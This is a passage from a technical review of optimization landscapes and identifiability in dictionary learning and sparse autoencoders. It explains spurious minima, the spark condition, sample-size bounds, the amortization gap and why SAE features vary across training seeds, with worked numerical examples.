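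In their survey, Zhang, Qu and Wright call this a discrete symmetry and analyze the loss landscape for data in which each point uses one dictionary column. They look for one column at a time by minimizing a smoothed sum of absolute values over the unit sphere. In three dimensions, with the true columns along the axes, the loss has six minima, one at each end of each axis. It also has twelve saddles, each halfway between two neighboring minima, and eight maxima, each equally far from all three axes. At every saddle and maximum, the loss curves downward toward the nearby solutions, so descent can escape. They describe the same pattern as common in problems with rotational symmetry: the minima are symmetric copies of the truth, and the loss falls in directions that break a tie between copies.

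*Complete Dictionary Recovery over the Sphere I* (Sun, Qu and Wright, 2015) proved a version for less artificial data. The data matrix is $Y=A_0X_0$, where the dictionary $A_0$ is complete, meaning square and invertible. Each coefficient in $X_0$ is nonzero independently with probability $\theta<1/3$, and the nonzero coefficients follow a bell curve centered on zero.

Their method looks for a unit vector $q$ that makes $q^TY$ as sparse as possible. Because $A_0$ is invertible, every row of $X_0$ equals $q^TY$ for some $q$, up to scale. Any other $q$ gives a mixture of rows, which is less sparse. If $\theta=0.1$, a single row is nonzero in 10% of its entries, but a mixture of two rows is nonzero in 19%. The method finds one row, removes it from the problem and repeats. Once all rows of $X_0$ are known, solving a system of linear equations gives the dictionary.

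Sun and colleagues showed that, given enough data, this loss has with high probability no spurious local minima and negative curvature at every saddle. Their algorithm uses curvature information to recover the dictionary from any starting point in polynomial time. *Analysis of the Optimization Landscapes for Overcomplete Representation Learning* (Qu, Zhai and colleagues, 2019) cites later methods that also succeed efficiently from random starts. Recovery is exact up to order, sign and scale, the same differences that the equivalence $A'=APD$ ignores. Unlike in matrix completion, successful runs with different seeds find the same features. This depends on both the shape of the loss and the data having only one sparse dictionary.

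The same paper includes an early seed experiment on real images. Sun and colleagues cut each $512\times512$ photograph into 4,096 patches of $8\times8$ pixels and learned an orthogonal dictionary of 64 directions from each of 100 random starts. The final values of the sparsity objective differed by less than 0.1%. They reported only these values, so the experiment doesn't show that the 100 dictionaries contained the same directions.

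### Where the guarantees stop

The best-understood limits come from matrix sensing, in which the data are linear measurements $\mathcal A(M)$ of an unknown matrix $M$ of rank $r$. The restricted isometry constant $\delta$ says how much the measurements can distort the size of low-rank matrices:

$$\left|\frac{\|\mathcal A(E)\|^2}{\|E\|_F^2}-1\right|\le\delta$$

for every nonzero matrix $E$ of rank at most $2r$, where $\|E\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. If $\delta=0$, the problem behaves like plain factorization.

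Earlier proofs had ruled out spurious local minima when $\delta<1/5$. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Bounds for the Inexistence of Spurious Local Minima* (Zhang, Sojoudi and Lavaei, 2019) showed that the exact threshold for rank one is $1/2$. *Sharp Global Guarantees for Nonconvex Low-Rank Matrix Recovery in the Overparameterized Regime* (Richard Zhang, 2021) proved that the same threshold applies at any rank when only an upper bound on the true rank is known. Some problems with $\delta\ge 1/2$ have spurious minima.

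In one counterexample with $4\times4$ matrices and $\delta=1/2$, stochastic gradient descent got stuck in 11 of 100 runs. At that rate, about 20% of random seed pairs would have one success and one failure. Fitting the rank-1 target with a rank-2 model removed the spurious minima, and all 100 runs succeeded. Zhang cautions that extra rank helps only if the measurements also preserve the size of higher-rank matrices.

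Matrix completion also has hard cases. *Factorization Approach for Low-complexity Matrix Completion Problems* (2021) constructs $n\times n$ problems of rank $r$ with at least $2^{n-2r}-1$ distinct classes of spurious local minima, which is at least 65,535 for $n=20$ and $r=2$. These problems use specially chosen patterns of observed entries, whereas the guarantee for matrix completion assumes randomly observed entries.

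Training may still succeed when a condition fails. *Sharp Restricted Isometry Thresholds for Global Minima of Rank-Restricted Matrix LASSO* (Zhang, 2026) describes a widespread belief that practical problems have spurious solutions but that descent from random starts avoids them. Nobody has a general proof of this. The known conditions also become harder to satisfy as the model's rank grows, so the theory doesn't support simply making the model larger.

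### More directions than dimensions

The method for complete dictionaries breaks down when the dictionary is overcomplete, because the rows of $X_0$ can no longer all be recovered as combinations of the rows of $Y$. The main landscape results for this case look for dictionary columns directly. They maximize

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{F}\langle a_i,x\rangle^4$$

over unit vectors $x$, where $a_1,\dots,a_F$ are the true directions in $d$ dimensions. The fourth power rewards a vector that has one large overlap and many small ones, as a true direction does.

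*On the Optimization Landscape of Tensor Decompositions* (Ge and Ma, 2017) analyses this function for random directions $a_i$ with standard normal entries. A tensor is an array with more than two indices, and the one in the paper is a sum of fourth-order products of the $a_i$. Ge and Ma proved that when $d$ is large and $F$ is well above $d$ but well below $d^2$, the region where $f(x)$ exceeds $3F$ by at least a small margin has exactly $2F$ local maxima, each close to the direction of one $a_i$ or its opposite. These solutions are isolated points, unlike the connected families of solutions in matrix problems.

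The average value of $f$ at a random start is exactly $3F$. With 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions, that is 24,576, while the value at a true direction is about $512^2=262{,}144$. The theorem therefore requires a starting value only slightly above average, but Qu and colleagues object that the share of the sphere meeting this requirement shrinks toward zero as the dimension grows. The theorem also gives no method for finding such a start. Ge and Ma left open whether spurious maxima exist below the required value.

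Qu and colleagues proved, under stricter conditions, that every local optimum on the whole sphere is close to a true direction and that the objective improves along some direction from every saddle. The true directions must have length 1 and form a tight frame, meaning they cover all directions of the space evenly. Their coherence, the largest absolute cosine between any two of them, must be below $1/40$. The coefficients must follow the same random model as in the complete case, with $\theta<1/3$. The ratio $F/d$ must stay below a limit that approaches 3 as the coherence approaches zero.

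In their simulations, descent from random starts succeeded up to about $F=d^2$, far beyond the proven range. They think it more likely that there are no spurious optima and the proof is too weak than that spurious optima exist and descent avoids them. The theorem gives no convergence rate, and each run finds only one direction. In 64 dimensions, the number of independent runs needed to recover the full dictionary was roughly proportional to $F\log F$.

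### Which assumptions sparse autoencoders break

SAE dictionaries are usually too large for these theorems. The 8,192-latent SAE for Pythia-70m has 16 directions per dimension, against a proven limit of at most 3. The coherence condition fails as well. Qu and colleagues cite the Welch bound, a general lower limit on coherence,

$$\mu\ge\sqrt{\frac{F-d}{(F-1)d}},$$

which comes to 0.043 for 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions. No dictionary of that shape can have a coherence below $1/40=0.025$, however its directions are arranged.

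The training problem also differs, because the guarantees for sparse dictionaries cover recovering one row or one column at a time, while an SAE learns every column together with the encoder that computes the coefficients. Zhang, Qu and Wright listed the landscape of learning an overcomplete dictionary and its coefficients together as an open question. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, states that methods alternating between the two converge to the correct solution "at least locally". A local guarantee covers only runs that start close enough to the correct dictionary, so it may not apply to a run from an arbitrary seed. An SAE is also more restricted than these alternating methods, because its encoder must compute all the coefficients in one pass.

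The theorems assume that the data are exact sparse combinations of a true dictionary, with independent coefficients that are equally likely to be positive or negative. In the usual designs, SAE latents are never negative. Language features are not independent, since a feature for the word "short" can be present only when the feature for words starting with S is. Features also differ greatly in frequency, and nobody knows whether a language model's activations have an exact sparse dictionary.

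Finally, the sparsity step makes the SAE nonlinear, so the results for linear autoencoders don't carry over. Even ordinary two-layer ReLU networks can have spurious minima. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) studies networks trained to imitate another network of the same kind. When the two networks had the same width, runs ended at several distinct loss levels. With two extra hidden units, most runs in one 17-unit test ended near zero loss. Tang and colleagues found that both guarantees can fail for a simplified SAE loss. The loss can have spurious partial minima, which no change to the encoder alone or the decoder alone improves, and some zero-loss solutions contain none of the true features.

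## When data determine a sparse dictionary uniquely

A dictionary is identifiable if the data determine it up to the order and scale of its columns. Identifiability depends on the data, the dictionary and the sparsity level, but not on the training algorithm, and a benign landscape doesn't guarantee it. Whether gradient descent finds an identifiable dictionary is a separate question, and most of the theorems below address only one of the two.

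### The spark condition

Suppose that every activation vector is $h=Af$, where the dictionary $A$ has $F$ columns in $d$ dimensions and the code $f$ is $k$-sparse, meaning that it has at most $k$ nonzero entries. The dictionary satisfies the spark condition if, for all $k$-sparse codes,

$$Af=Af' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=f'.$$

Two $k$-sparse codes differ in at most $2k$ entries, so the condition holds exactly when every set of $2k$ columns is linearly independent. The four-direction dictionary from the first worked example satisfies it for $k=1$, since no two of its directions lie on the same line. It fails for $k=2$, because $2d_1+3d_2$ and $3.6d_3+0.2d_4$ both equal $(2,3)$. When the condition fails, some activations have more than one $k$-sparse code, even when the dictionary is known.

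Garfinkle and Hillar (2016) note in *On the uniqueness and stability of dictionaries for sparse representation* that almost every matrix satisfies the condition if $d\ge 2k$, which allows $k$ up to 256 in 512 dimensions. But checking a given matrix is NP-hard, so no known method is efficient for large dictionaries. A faster test uses the coherence $\mu$, since the condition holds if $(2k-1)\mu<1$. The Welch bound limits how small $\mu$ can be, so this test can't certify any dictionary of 8,192 directions in 512 dimensions for $k$ above 12.

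### How much data is enough

The main uniqueness theorem comes from Hillar and Sommer (2011), in *When can dictionary learning uniquely recover sparse data from subsamples?* They constructed a set of

$$N=k\binom{F}{k}^2$$

There is a set of $k$-sparse codes for which the resulting data determine any dictionary $A$ that satisfies the spark condition, up to the order and scale of its columns. If another dictionary $B$ with $F$ columns reproduces the data exactly from $k$-sparse codes, then $A=BPD$ for some reordering $P$ and rescaling $D$. Song and colleagues use a version that requires both dictionaries to satisfy the spark condition, but the original theorem requires this only of $A$.

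The proof counts combinations of active features, of which there are $\binom{F}{k}$.

- The data include $k\binom{F}{k}$ points from each combination in $A$, chosen so that any $k$ of them are linearly independent.
- $B$ also has only $\binom{F}{k}$ combinations, so at least $k$ of those points must share one. These points span the same $k$-dimensional subspace in both dictionaries.
- Intersecting the subspaces isolates single columns. With $k=2$, the plane of features 1 and 2 meets the plane of features 1 and 3 in a line, which is the direction of feature 1. $B$ has the same planes, so it has the same line.

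The last step depends on features occurring in varied combinations. If features 1 and 2 only ever occurred together, the data would determine the plane they span but not the two directions within it.

Hillar and Sommer also proved that far fewer random codes are enough for a given dictionary, since $k+1$ from each combination determine it with probability one. Garfinkle and Hillar later found a bound that also allows for noise. The table gives the sample sizes for a toy problem and for a typical SAE.

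| Guarantee | Sufficient samples | $F=16$, $k=3$ | $F=16{,}384$, $k=64$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set of codes for all dictionaries | $k\binom{F}{k}^2$ | 940,800 | about $10^{363}$ |
| Garfinkle and Hillar, with noise | $F(k-1)\binom{F}{k}+F$ | 17,936 | about $10^{187}$ |
| Random codes, given dictionary | $(k+1)\binom{F}{k}$ | 2,240 | about $10^{182}$ |

SAE training runs use hundreds of millions to billions of activation vectors, so none of these guarantees applies to them. The guarantees do apply to toy problems such as Song and colleagues' synthetic experiment, which has 16 features in 8 dimensions, $k=3$ and 50,000 samples. With about 89 samples for each of the 560 combinations of three features, the data almost certainly determine the dictionary. If SAEs trained on these data disagree, the cause is the SAE or its training.

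These sample sizes are sufficient but not necessary, and the minimum is unknown. Garfinkle and Hillar showed that the data need not contain every combination of features. If the features are arranged in a circle, the $F$ groups of $k$ neighbours are enough. If $k=\sqrt F$, the features can be arranged in a square grid, and the rows and columns are enough. For 16,384 features and $k=128$, this takes only 256 combinations. The guaranteed sample size stays large because another dictionary could represent the points from one combination using many of its own combinations. If that dictionary also uses a limited number of combinations, a practical amount of data suffices. In simulations of small cases, the chance of success rose quickly toward one at a small fraction of the guaranteed sample size.

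When the data are noisy, the error in each recovered column is at most a constant times the reconstruction error. But the guarantee weakens quickly if the learned dictionary has too many columns, which is a serious problem for SAEs because nobody knows the true number of features. In the circular arrangement, the guarantee covers $k-1$ fewer features for each extra column. With 16,384 true features and $k=64$, it covers only four features if the dictionary has 260 extra columns, and none if it has 261.

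### A local guarantee with noise and outliers

*Sparse and spurious* (Gribonval, Jenatton and Bach, 2014) studies a loss closer to that of a ReLU SAE, with squared reconstruction error plus an L1 penalty. The paper optimizes the code for each data point separately instead of using an encoder. The data are random combinations of $k$ dictionary columns plus noise, mixed with some outliers that need not follow this model. With high probability, the loss has a local minimum close to the true dictionary, and the distance between them shrinks toward zero as the noise and the penalty do. The result still holds with a limited amount of outlier data.

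The number of samples needed grows as $dF^3$. Ignoring constants, that is about $3\times10^{15}$ for 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, which is far below $10^{182}$ but more than a million times the number of tokens in a billion-token training run. The theorem also requires nearly perpendicular features. The absolute cosines between any column and any $k$ others must sum to at most 1/4. For random directions in a dictionary of this size, the 64 largest absolute cosines with a given column sum to about 7.

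Even when the conditions hold, the loss may have other local minima, and the theorem doesn't establish that the minimum near the true dictionary is the lowest. So it doesn't guarantee that two runs from arbitrary seeds will agree.

### Recovery results for sparse autoencoders

An SAE must compute its codes with an encoder, which can miss features even when the dictionary is correct. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example with feature directions $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$. If their strengths are 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation vector is $(0.5,0.2)$. An optimal SAE with the correct directions produces the code $(0.5,0.2,0)$. This code reconstructs the activation perfectly, but it gives the second feature a strength of 0.2 instead of 1.0 and the third a strength of 0 instead of 0.8.

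This can't happen when only one feature is active. Cui and colleagues proved that recovery works under extreme sparsity, as the probability that any given feature is absent approaches one. If the SAE has exactly as many latents as there are features, the optimal solution is unique up to order. The proof assumes an SAE with no biases or L1 penalty, whose decoder is the transpose of its encoder. It also assumes that no two features have a positive cosine. At most $2d$ directions in $d$ dimensions can satisfy this, or 1,024 in 512 dimensions, so the theorem can't cover a dictionary of 8,192 features in that space. Typical SAEs also aren't close to one active feature per token.

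Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, model each activation as a sparse combination of features, several of which can be active at once. The coefficients are nonnegative because the opposite of a feature direction would often mean something quite different. Nonnegativity alone doesn't make the dictionary unique, as the two codes for $(2,3)$ show, so they define identifiability separately. They prove that a training method that adjusts each latent's bias recovers all the features when the data follow this model and meet further conditions. The proof doesn't cover standard ReLU or TopK training.

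Song and colleagues connect TopK SAEs to the Hillar–Sommer theorem through a round trip. Take a $k$-sparse code $f$, decode it to $Af$, and pass the result through the encoder $E$. If this always returns the original code, the spark condition follows in one line:

$$Af=Af' \quad\Longrightarrow\quad f=E(Af)=E(Af')=f'.$$

If two TopK SAEs both have this property and perfectly reconstruct data that contain the theorem's special codes, their dictionaries must contain the same features. TopK provides the required sparsity, but this guarantee is most likely to fail because of the encoder.

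### The amortization gap

For an overcomplete TopK SAE with $k\ge2$, a perfect round trip is impossible. If features $i$ and $j$ can be active together at any strengths, returning both strengths correctly requires encoder row $i$ to have a dot product of 1 with dictionary column $i$ and 0 with column $j$. If this held for every pair, the encoder matrix times the dictionary would be the $F\times F$ identity matrix. This is impossible because the identity has rank $F$, while the product has rank at most $d<F$.

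The unwanted dot products can be small, but they cannot all be zero. If each row has a dot product of 1 with its own column, the dot products between rows and other columns have a root-mean-square size of at least 0.043 for 8,192 latents in 512 dimensions. If 64 latents are active with equal strength and the errors have random signs, each score is off by about a third of that strength. Song and colleagues require only an approximate round trip, which shows that two codes with the same output are close, but not that they are equal.

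*Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt, 2024) proves that an encoder with one linear step followed by a nonlinearity can't recover all $k$-sparse codes, even when a slower method could. The amortization gap is the accuracy lost by using such an encoder instead of finding the best code for each input separately.

The gap can be large even for a known dictionary. In the first worked example, the encoder scores for $h=(2,3)$ are 2, 3, 3.6 and 0.2. With $k=2$, the SAE keeps the second and third, and reconstructs

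$$3\,(0,1)+3.6\,(0.6,0.8)=(2.16,\,5.88),$$

with a squared error of 8.32. The same two directions with coefficients of 1/3 and 10/3 reconstruct $h$ exactly. The encoder overshoots because the directions overlap and both scores include the shared part. Another encoder could fix this input, but no single linear step can fix every combination. According to *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (2026), the gap closes only if the encoder is both expressive enough and trained well enough.

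O'Neill and colleagues tested this on synthetic data with 16 features, 8 dimensions and 3 active features, keeping the decoder fixed at the true dictionary. Correlation with the true codes was nearly 10% higher for an encoder with a hidden layer than for the standard one, and highest when the codes were optimized separately for each input. When the dictionary also had to be learned, models with hidden-layer encoders recovered it about 10% better than the SAE. The encoder therefore affects which dictionary training finds. Even if the data determine a unique sparse dictionary, the SAE's loss may be lowest at a different dictionary that better suits its encoder.

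A stable dictionary doesn't guarantee stable codes. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that for some dictionaries, two encoders can reconstruct the data equally well while activating different latents. It also reports that in TopK SAEs trained on Pythia-160M with different seeds, matched dictionary directions had a mean cosine of 0.813, but only about 40% of the latents active in either of two runs on the same input were active in both.

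### Why more data cannot guarantee agreement

Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared an SAE trained on a full dataset with one trained on a random fraction of it. They proved that the features of the two SAEs converge as the dataset grows, in both the encoder and the decoder, under four conditions:

- **Same objective.** Both runs use the same architecture, preprocessing, sparsity mechanism and loss weights.
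- **Statistical consistency.** As the data grow, the loss on each sample approaches the loss on the full population of activations, for all parameter settings at once.
- **Successful optimization.** Training approaches the lowest loss on its sample.
- **Identifiability.** All SAEs with the lowest population loss have the same features, up to order, and SAEs with clearly different features have a higher loss.

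The proof combines these results. With enough data, both runs minimize nearly the same function. Both get close to its minimum, and every minimum has the same features. The same argument applies to two seeds on the same data.

The theorem assumes that the hardest requirements are met, so it isn't evidence that real SAEs will agree. It is useful because it separates those requirements. More data helps directly with statistical consistency, but it can't single out one dictionary from a set of equally good ones. Even with infinite data, a linear autoencoder's hidden units could be rotated without worsening the fit. More data doesn't ensure successful optimization either. Some runs in the $4\times4$ matrix-sensing example got stuck even though the measurements contained no noise.

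In practice, more data improves agreement. For BatchTopK SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Ghosh and colleagues measured the share of features that matched a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens in both encoder and decoder. It rose from 2.2% with 5 million tokens to 16.9% with 25 million and 28.9% with 50 million, although reconstruction was already close to the reference at 5 million. These runs probably started from the same weights. The paper lists three matched pairs from a ReLU SAE as examples, and in two of them the latent has the same index in both runs, which would be very unlikely with different seeds. The figures therefore don't show how much agreement between seeds would improve with more data.

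### What can be tested on real activations

| Condition | Test |
|---|---|
| At most $k$ active latents | True by design in a TopK SAE |
| Low reconstruction error | Measure it on new activations |
| Approximate round trip | Decode sample codes and encode them again |
| Spark condition | Too slow in general, but possible for observed combinations |
| Enough variety in the true codes | No direct test, because the true codes are unknown |
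| Same objective | Compare the training settings |
| Statistical consistency | Partial: compare the loss on training data and new data |
| Successful optimization | Another run with a lower loss disproves it, but no test confirms it |
| Identifiability of the SAE loss | Different dictionaries with the same lowest loss would disprove it |

Garfinkle and Hillar point out that one could, in principle, prove a solution unique by checking that the learned dictionary and codes meet their conditions. For an SAE, this check would take far too much computation and data.

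Nelson and colleagues replace the spark condition with a more practical one. It applies only to combinations of columns that the SAE uses, and requires the columns in any two of these combinations, taken together, to be close to perpendicular. They proved that two SAEs must have nearly the same dictionary and codes if this condition holds, the codes are varied enough, and the reconstruction error is small on almost every input. The remaining difference goes to zero as the reconstruction error does.

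They estimated how far the columns deviate from perpendicular, using the $2k$ highest-scoring latents for each input. For a TopK SAE on Pythia-160M, the deviation was 0.183, compared with about 0.10 for random directions and 0 for perpendicular columns. The mean squared reconstruction error was 0.166 on inputs scaled to length 1. Neither the deviation nor the error is close to zero, so the theorem gives little assurance for this SAE.

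Two runs can reach the same loss with different dictionaries even when the minimum is unique, because both may have stopped at equally poor solutions.

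## Spurious minima and multiple solutions in the sparse autoencoder loss

Whether SAE training can stop at a poor solution depends on the shape of the loss. Tang and colleagues analyze that shape for a simplified SAE without biases. They assume that every activation vector is an exact sum of fixed unit-length feature directions, weighted by nonnegative feature strengths, and that each feature is absent with probability at least $S$. Their proofs also require the features to occur independently.

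### One feature at a time

If features are rare enough, nearly every nonzero activation vector contains only one. Tang and colleagues therefore replace the full loss with a sum over features that appear alone:

$$\tilde{\mathcal L}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} M_i\,\|w_i-W_{dec}\,\sigma(W_{enc}w_i)\|^2.$$

Here $w_i$ is the direction of true feature $i$, and $n$ is the number of true features. The weight $M_i$ is the probability that feature $i$ is the only active one, times its mean squared strength. Moving the strength into the weight works for ReLU and TopK because doubling the input doubles the output, but it doesn't work for JumpReLU, whose threshold is fixed.

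The approximation requires $1-S\le 1/n$, and its error is at most $n^2C(1-S)^2$, where $C$ is the largest squared reconstruction error on any input. If every feature is absent with probability exactly $S$, then $n(1-S)$ is the average number of active features, and the bound is $C$ times the square of that average. With one active feature on average, the bound is $C$, which is uninformative. With 0.1 on average, it drops to $0.01C$, but about 90% of activation vectors contain no feature. Even the synthetic benchmark in the same paper has 10 active features per input on average. Tang and colleagues list this extreme sparsity among their limitations, and the results below are best read as a guide to what can go wrong.

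### Convex in each half

An activation pattern records which features activate which latents. Within one pattern, if either the encoder or the decoder weights are fixed, each reconstruction is linear in the other set, so the loss is convex in that set. Tang and colleagues call the loss piecewise biconvex because this holds separately within each pattern.

One could train such a model by solving for the best decoder, then for the best encoder within the current pattern, and repeating. The loss would never rise, but the procedure can stop at a partial minimum, where neither the encoder nor the decoder can be improved while the other stays fixed. Biconvexity also gives no way to compare patterns, and a large SAE has far too many to check one by one.

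### Zero loss without the true features

The simplified loss is zero if and only if the autoencoder reconstructs every true feature without error when that feature is presented alone. When there are more latents than true features, many solutions meet this condition. Tang and colleagues show an example with four true features in which the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions match a true feature.

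A smaller case is easy to check by hand. The true features are $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and a TopK SAE with $k=2$ has four latents. Its encoder rows equal its decoder columns:

$$(0.6,0.8),\quad(-0.8,0.6),\quad(-0.6,-0.8),\quad(0.8,-0.6).$$

The feature $(1,0)$ gets scores of 0.6, −0.8, −0.6 and 0.8. The SAE keeps the first and last, and reconstructs

$$0.6\,(0.6,0.8)+0.8\,(0.8,-0.6)=(1,0).$$

The rotated dictionary also reconstructs the other feature exactly. Dictionaries rotated by any other angle reconstruct both features exactly too, so a continuous family of dictionaries has zero loss. The same construction works for a ReLU SAE with no L1 penalty in any number of dimensions. In 768 dimensions, a rotated set of perpendicular axes and their opposites (1,536 latents) reconstructs every possible vector, although half of them fire on each input.

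These solutions use more active latents than there are active features. With $k=1$ they disappear, because a single column can reproduce a feature only by pointing in its direction, so zero loss implies full recovery. *Same Concept, Different Directions* (2026) proves a related result for data with two sets of feature directions. If the SAE keeps only its largest activation and has enough latents, a dictionary containing all the true directions, in any permutation, minimizes the loss to leading order as features become extremely rare. An L1 penalty also favors the true dictionary, because the rotated one needs a larger total activation.

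The danger is therefore greatest for a TopK SAE whose $k$ exceeds the number of features present, which nobody knows for a language model. A result from GPT-2 is consistent with this. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised $k$ from 32 to 80, explained variance rose from 0.862 to 0.902, but so did the share of unstable features, from 5.3% to 11.8%.

Tang and colleagues also bound the loss of the true dictionary by $n^2c^2\sum_i M_i$, where $c$ is the largest cosine between two features. With 1,000 features and $c=0.1$, this bound is 10,000 times the loss of an SAE that always outputs zero, so it doesn't show that the true dictionary is near the global minimum.

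### A shared latent and a dead one

Tang and colleagues illustrate spurious partial minima with two features, $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, of equal weight $M_1=M_2=1$, and an SAE with two latents and $k=1$. Latent 1 has encoder row $(1,1)$ and decoder column $(0.5,0.5)$. Latent 2 is dead, and its weights are all zero.

- The feature $(1,0)$ gives latent 1 a score of 1. The reconstruction is $(0.5,0.5)$, with a squared error of 0.5.
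- The feature $(0,1)$ gives the same score and reconstruction, and again an error of 0.5.
- The loss is 1, while the correct dictionary has a loss of 0.

Within this activation pattern, neither the scores nor the decoder column can be improved alone. Given these scores, the best decoder column is the average of the two features, and given this column, the best score is 1 for both features.

That sounds like a trap, but the loss around the point has more structure. Let $a=(a_1,a_2)$ be latent 1's scores on the two features, and let $d$ be its decoder column. The two reconstructions are the columns of the matrix $da^T$, and the two features are the columns of the identity. The loss is therefore the error in approximating the identity with a matrix of rank one:

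$$\|I-da^T\|_F^2=2-2\,d\cdot a+\|d\|^2\|a\|^2.$$

No choice of $d$ and $a$ brings the loss below 1, but many choices give exactly 1. If $d=a=(\cos\theta,\sin\theta)$, the loss is $2-2+1=1$ for every angle $\theta$ from 0 to 90 degrees. The error on the first feature is $\sin^2\theta$ and the error on the second is $\cos^2\theta$, so turning the latent only moves error from one feature to the other. The published example is the 45-degree case, apart from a change of scale.

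At 0 degrees, latent 1 reconstructs the first feature perfectly and scores zero on the second, so the dead latent can now become active on the second feature. If its encoder row and decoder column both change from zero to $(0,0.1)$, it scores higher than latent 1 on that feature, and the loss falls to $(1-0.01)^2\approx0.98$. Increasing these weights further can reduce the loss to zero.

The example therefore lies in a flat valley with an exit at each end. The points between the ends are still spurious local minima by the usual definition, since no small change lowers the loss, and gradient descent without noise would stop there. But random variation between training batches could move a run along the flat valley, which would be harder at a minimum where the loss rises in every direction. The exits depend on the dead latent being close to firing. If its scores on both features were clearly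 negative, no small change would reactivate it, and something like resampling would be needed.

### When the valley tilts or closes

The floor is flat only because the features are perpendicular and have equal weight. If the first feature has weight 2, the loss along the valley becomes

$$2\sin^2\theta+\cos^2\theta=1+\sin^2\theta,$$

which slopes all the way down to the first feature. No partial minimum is left in which latent 1 serves both.

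This contradicts the paper's main theorem on partial minima. According to the theorem, there is a partial minimum with positive loss in every achievable pattern where each feature activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several features. The proof has a gap because, when it computes the slope of the loss with respect to an encoder row, it replaces each feature's direction, a vector, with the latent's score on that feature, a single number. This shows that the slope is zero when the row changes length, but doesn't show that it is zero when the row changes direction.

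The conclusion does hold for some overlapping features. If two features of equal weight have a cosine of 0.5, a latent halfway between them has a loss of 0.5, against 0.75 for a latent that points at one of them. The shared latent is now at a minimum of the loss, and unequal weights shift this minimum but don't remove it. Related features are thus more likely than unrelated ones to end up stuck on one latent.

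Even a true partial minimum need not be a local minimum, because changing the encoder and decoder together, as training does, can still lower the loss. For example, the saddle point of the two-weight loss $(1-we)^2$ is a partial minimum. The same happens in the two-feature example if $k=2$, so that latent 2 can fire even when latent 1 is more active. Changing latent 2's encoder row or decoder column alone has no effect while the other is zero. But changing the encoder row to $(0.1,0)$ and the decoder column to $(0.1,-0.1)$ moves the first reconstruction from $(0.5,0.5)$ to $(0.51,0.49)$ and lowers the total loss from 1 to 0.98, so this point is also a saddle point. Tang and colleagues write that gradient descent can get trapped at partial minima, but they prove nothing about where it ends up.

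### An account of feature absorption

The same framework offers an explanation of feature absorption. Tang and colleagues consider a latent that fires on all four breeds under the parent concept "dog". Shrinking the latent's encoder row relative to the activation threshold lowers every breed's score until the lowest-scoring breed, say border collies, no longer activates it. A new latent can then cover border collies, and the resulting pattern, in which the "dog" latent misses them, is achievable. Since the "dog" latent still responds to several features, the theorem on partial minima would imply that training can stop at this pattern.

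The argument has the same gap as that theorem, and two further problems. It requires a positive threshold, because shrinking a row in a ReLU SAE without biases never changes which scores are positive. It also treats the breeds as features that appear one at a time. In the usual examples of absorption, the general and the specific feature are present together, as with "starts with S" and "short", and using one latent to cover both reduces the number of active latents. A loss computed for one feature at a time doesn't capture that reduction. So the theory shows that an absorbing pattern can exist but doesn't explain why training would favor it.

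Absorption would make dictionaries depend on the seed if different runs split off different breeds. Paulo and Belrose doubt that absorption is the main cause of seed dependence, partly because it tends to increase with longer training, whereas agreement between their seeds improved. They found no absorption in their own SAEs, but those were trained on MLP outputs, and the standard absorption metric was tuned for the residual stream.

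### Evidence of real traps

Spurious minima are well established for ordinary ReLU networks. *Spurious Local Minima are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (Safran and Shamir, 2017) studies networks that sum the outputs of their ReLU units and are trained to imitate a target network with $m$ perpendicular weight vectors, so a loss of zero is always possible. It proves that spurious local minima exist for every $m$ from 6 to 20 when the two networks are the same size.

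Safran and Shamir's proof starts from failed training runs. They ran gradient descent until the slope was almost zero, then used exact computer arithmetic to check that the loss there was well above zero and curved upward in every direction. Because the curvature can change only so fast, a true local minimum must lie within a tiny distance of that point.

They also measured how often this happens, using 1,000 random starts for each size. The share of runs verified as stuck was 0.3% for 6 units, 34.6% for 10 and 94% for 20. Adding one spare unit cut the share for $m=10$ to 0.1%, and with two or more they found no spurious minima at any size they tested. These networks have no decoder to learn and no sparsity step, so the percentages don't carry over to SAEs. The benefit of spare units may not carry over either, since nobody knows how many true features an SAE has to cover.

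Safran and Shamir report the weights of one six-unit network stuck at a spurious minimum. Five units have a cosine similarity of about 0.95 with their targets, and the sixth has a similarity of −0.77. A network at a spurious minimum can therefore still learn most features almost correctly. This is relevant to a puzzle raised by Paulo and Belrose, who attribute seed dependence to the many local optima of a nonconvex loss but remark that one might have expected those optima to share more features than they found.

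They also suggest that TopK makes matters worse because it is discontinuous. In the two-feature example, suppose the dead latent has an encoder row of $(0,0.9)$ and a decoder column of $(0,1)$. Its score on the second feature is 0.9, below latent 1's score of 1, so TopK doesn't select it and the loss stays at 1. If the 0.9 is raised to 1.1, TopK selects the dead latent instead and the loss suddenly drops to 0.51. Until that switch, the loss has zero gradient with respect to the dead latent's weights, so gradient descent doesn't move them toward the better solution nearby.

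Discontinuity can't be the whole explanation, though. JumpReLU is also discontinuous at its threshold, yet in the GPT-2 comparison by Gerasimov and colleagues, 3.8% of its features were unstable, compared with 11.8% for TopK, at the same explained variance of 0.902. They think JumpReLU's sparsity penalty may account for part of the difference. TopK SAEs can also agree fairly well. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) report a PW-MCC of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on language model activations in *Position*, an earlier version of their paper on consistency.

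### Three causes of disagreement

Two runs can disagree because at least one is stuck at a worse minimum, because the loss has several equally good solutions, or because training stopped too early. Each cause predicts something different about the losses:

| Cause | Losses of separate runs | With more training |
|---|---|---|
| Worse minima | Differ, and the best runs should agree more if the global minimum is unique | The gaps remain |
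| Equally good solutions | Equal, although the features differ | Losses stay equal and the disagreement remains |
| Unfinished training | Still falling in each run | Losses fall and agreement rises |

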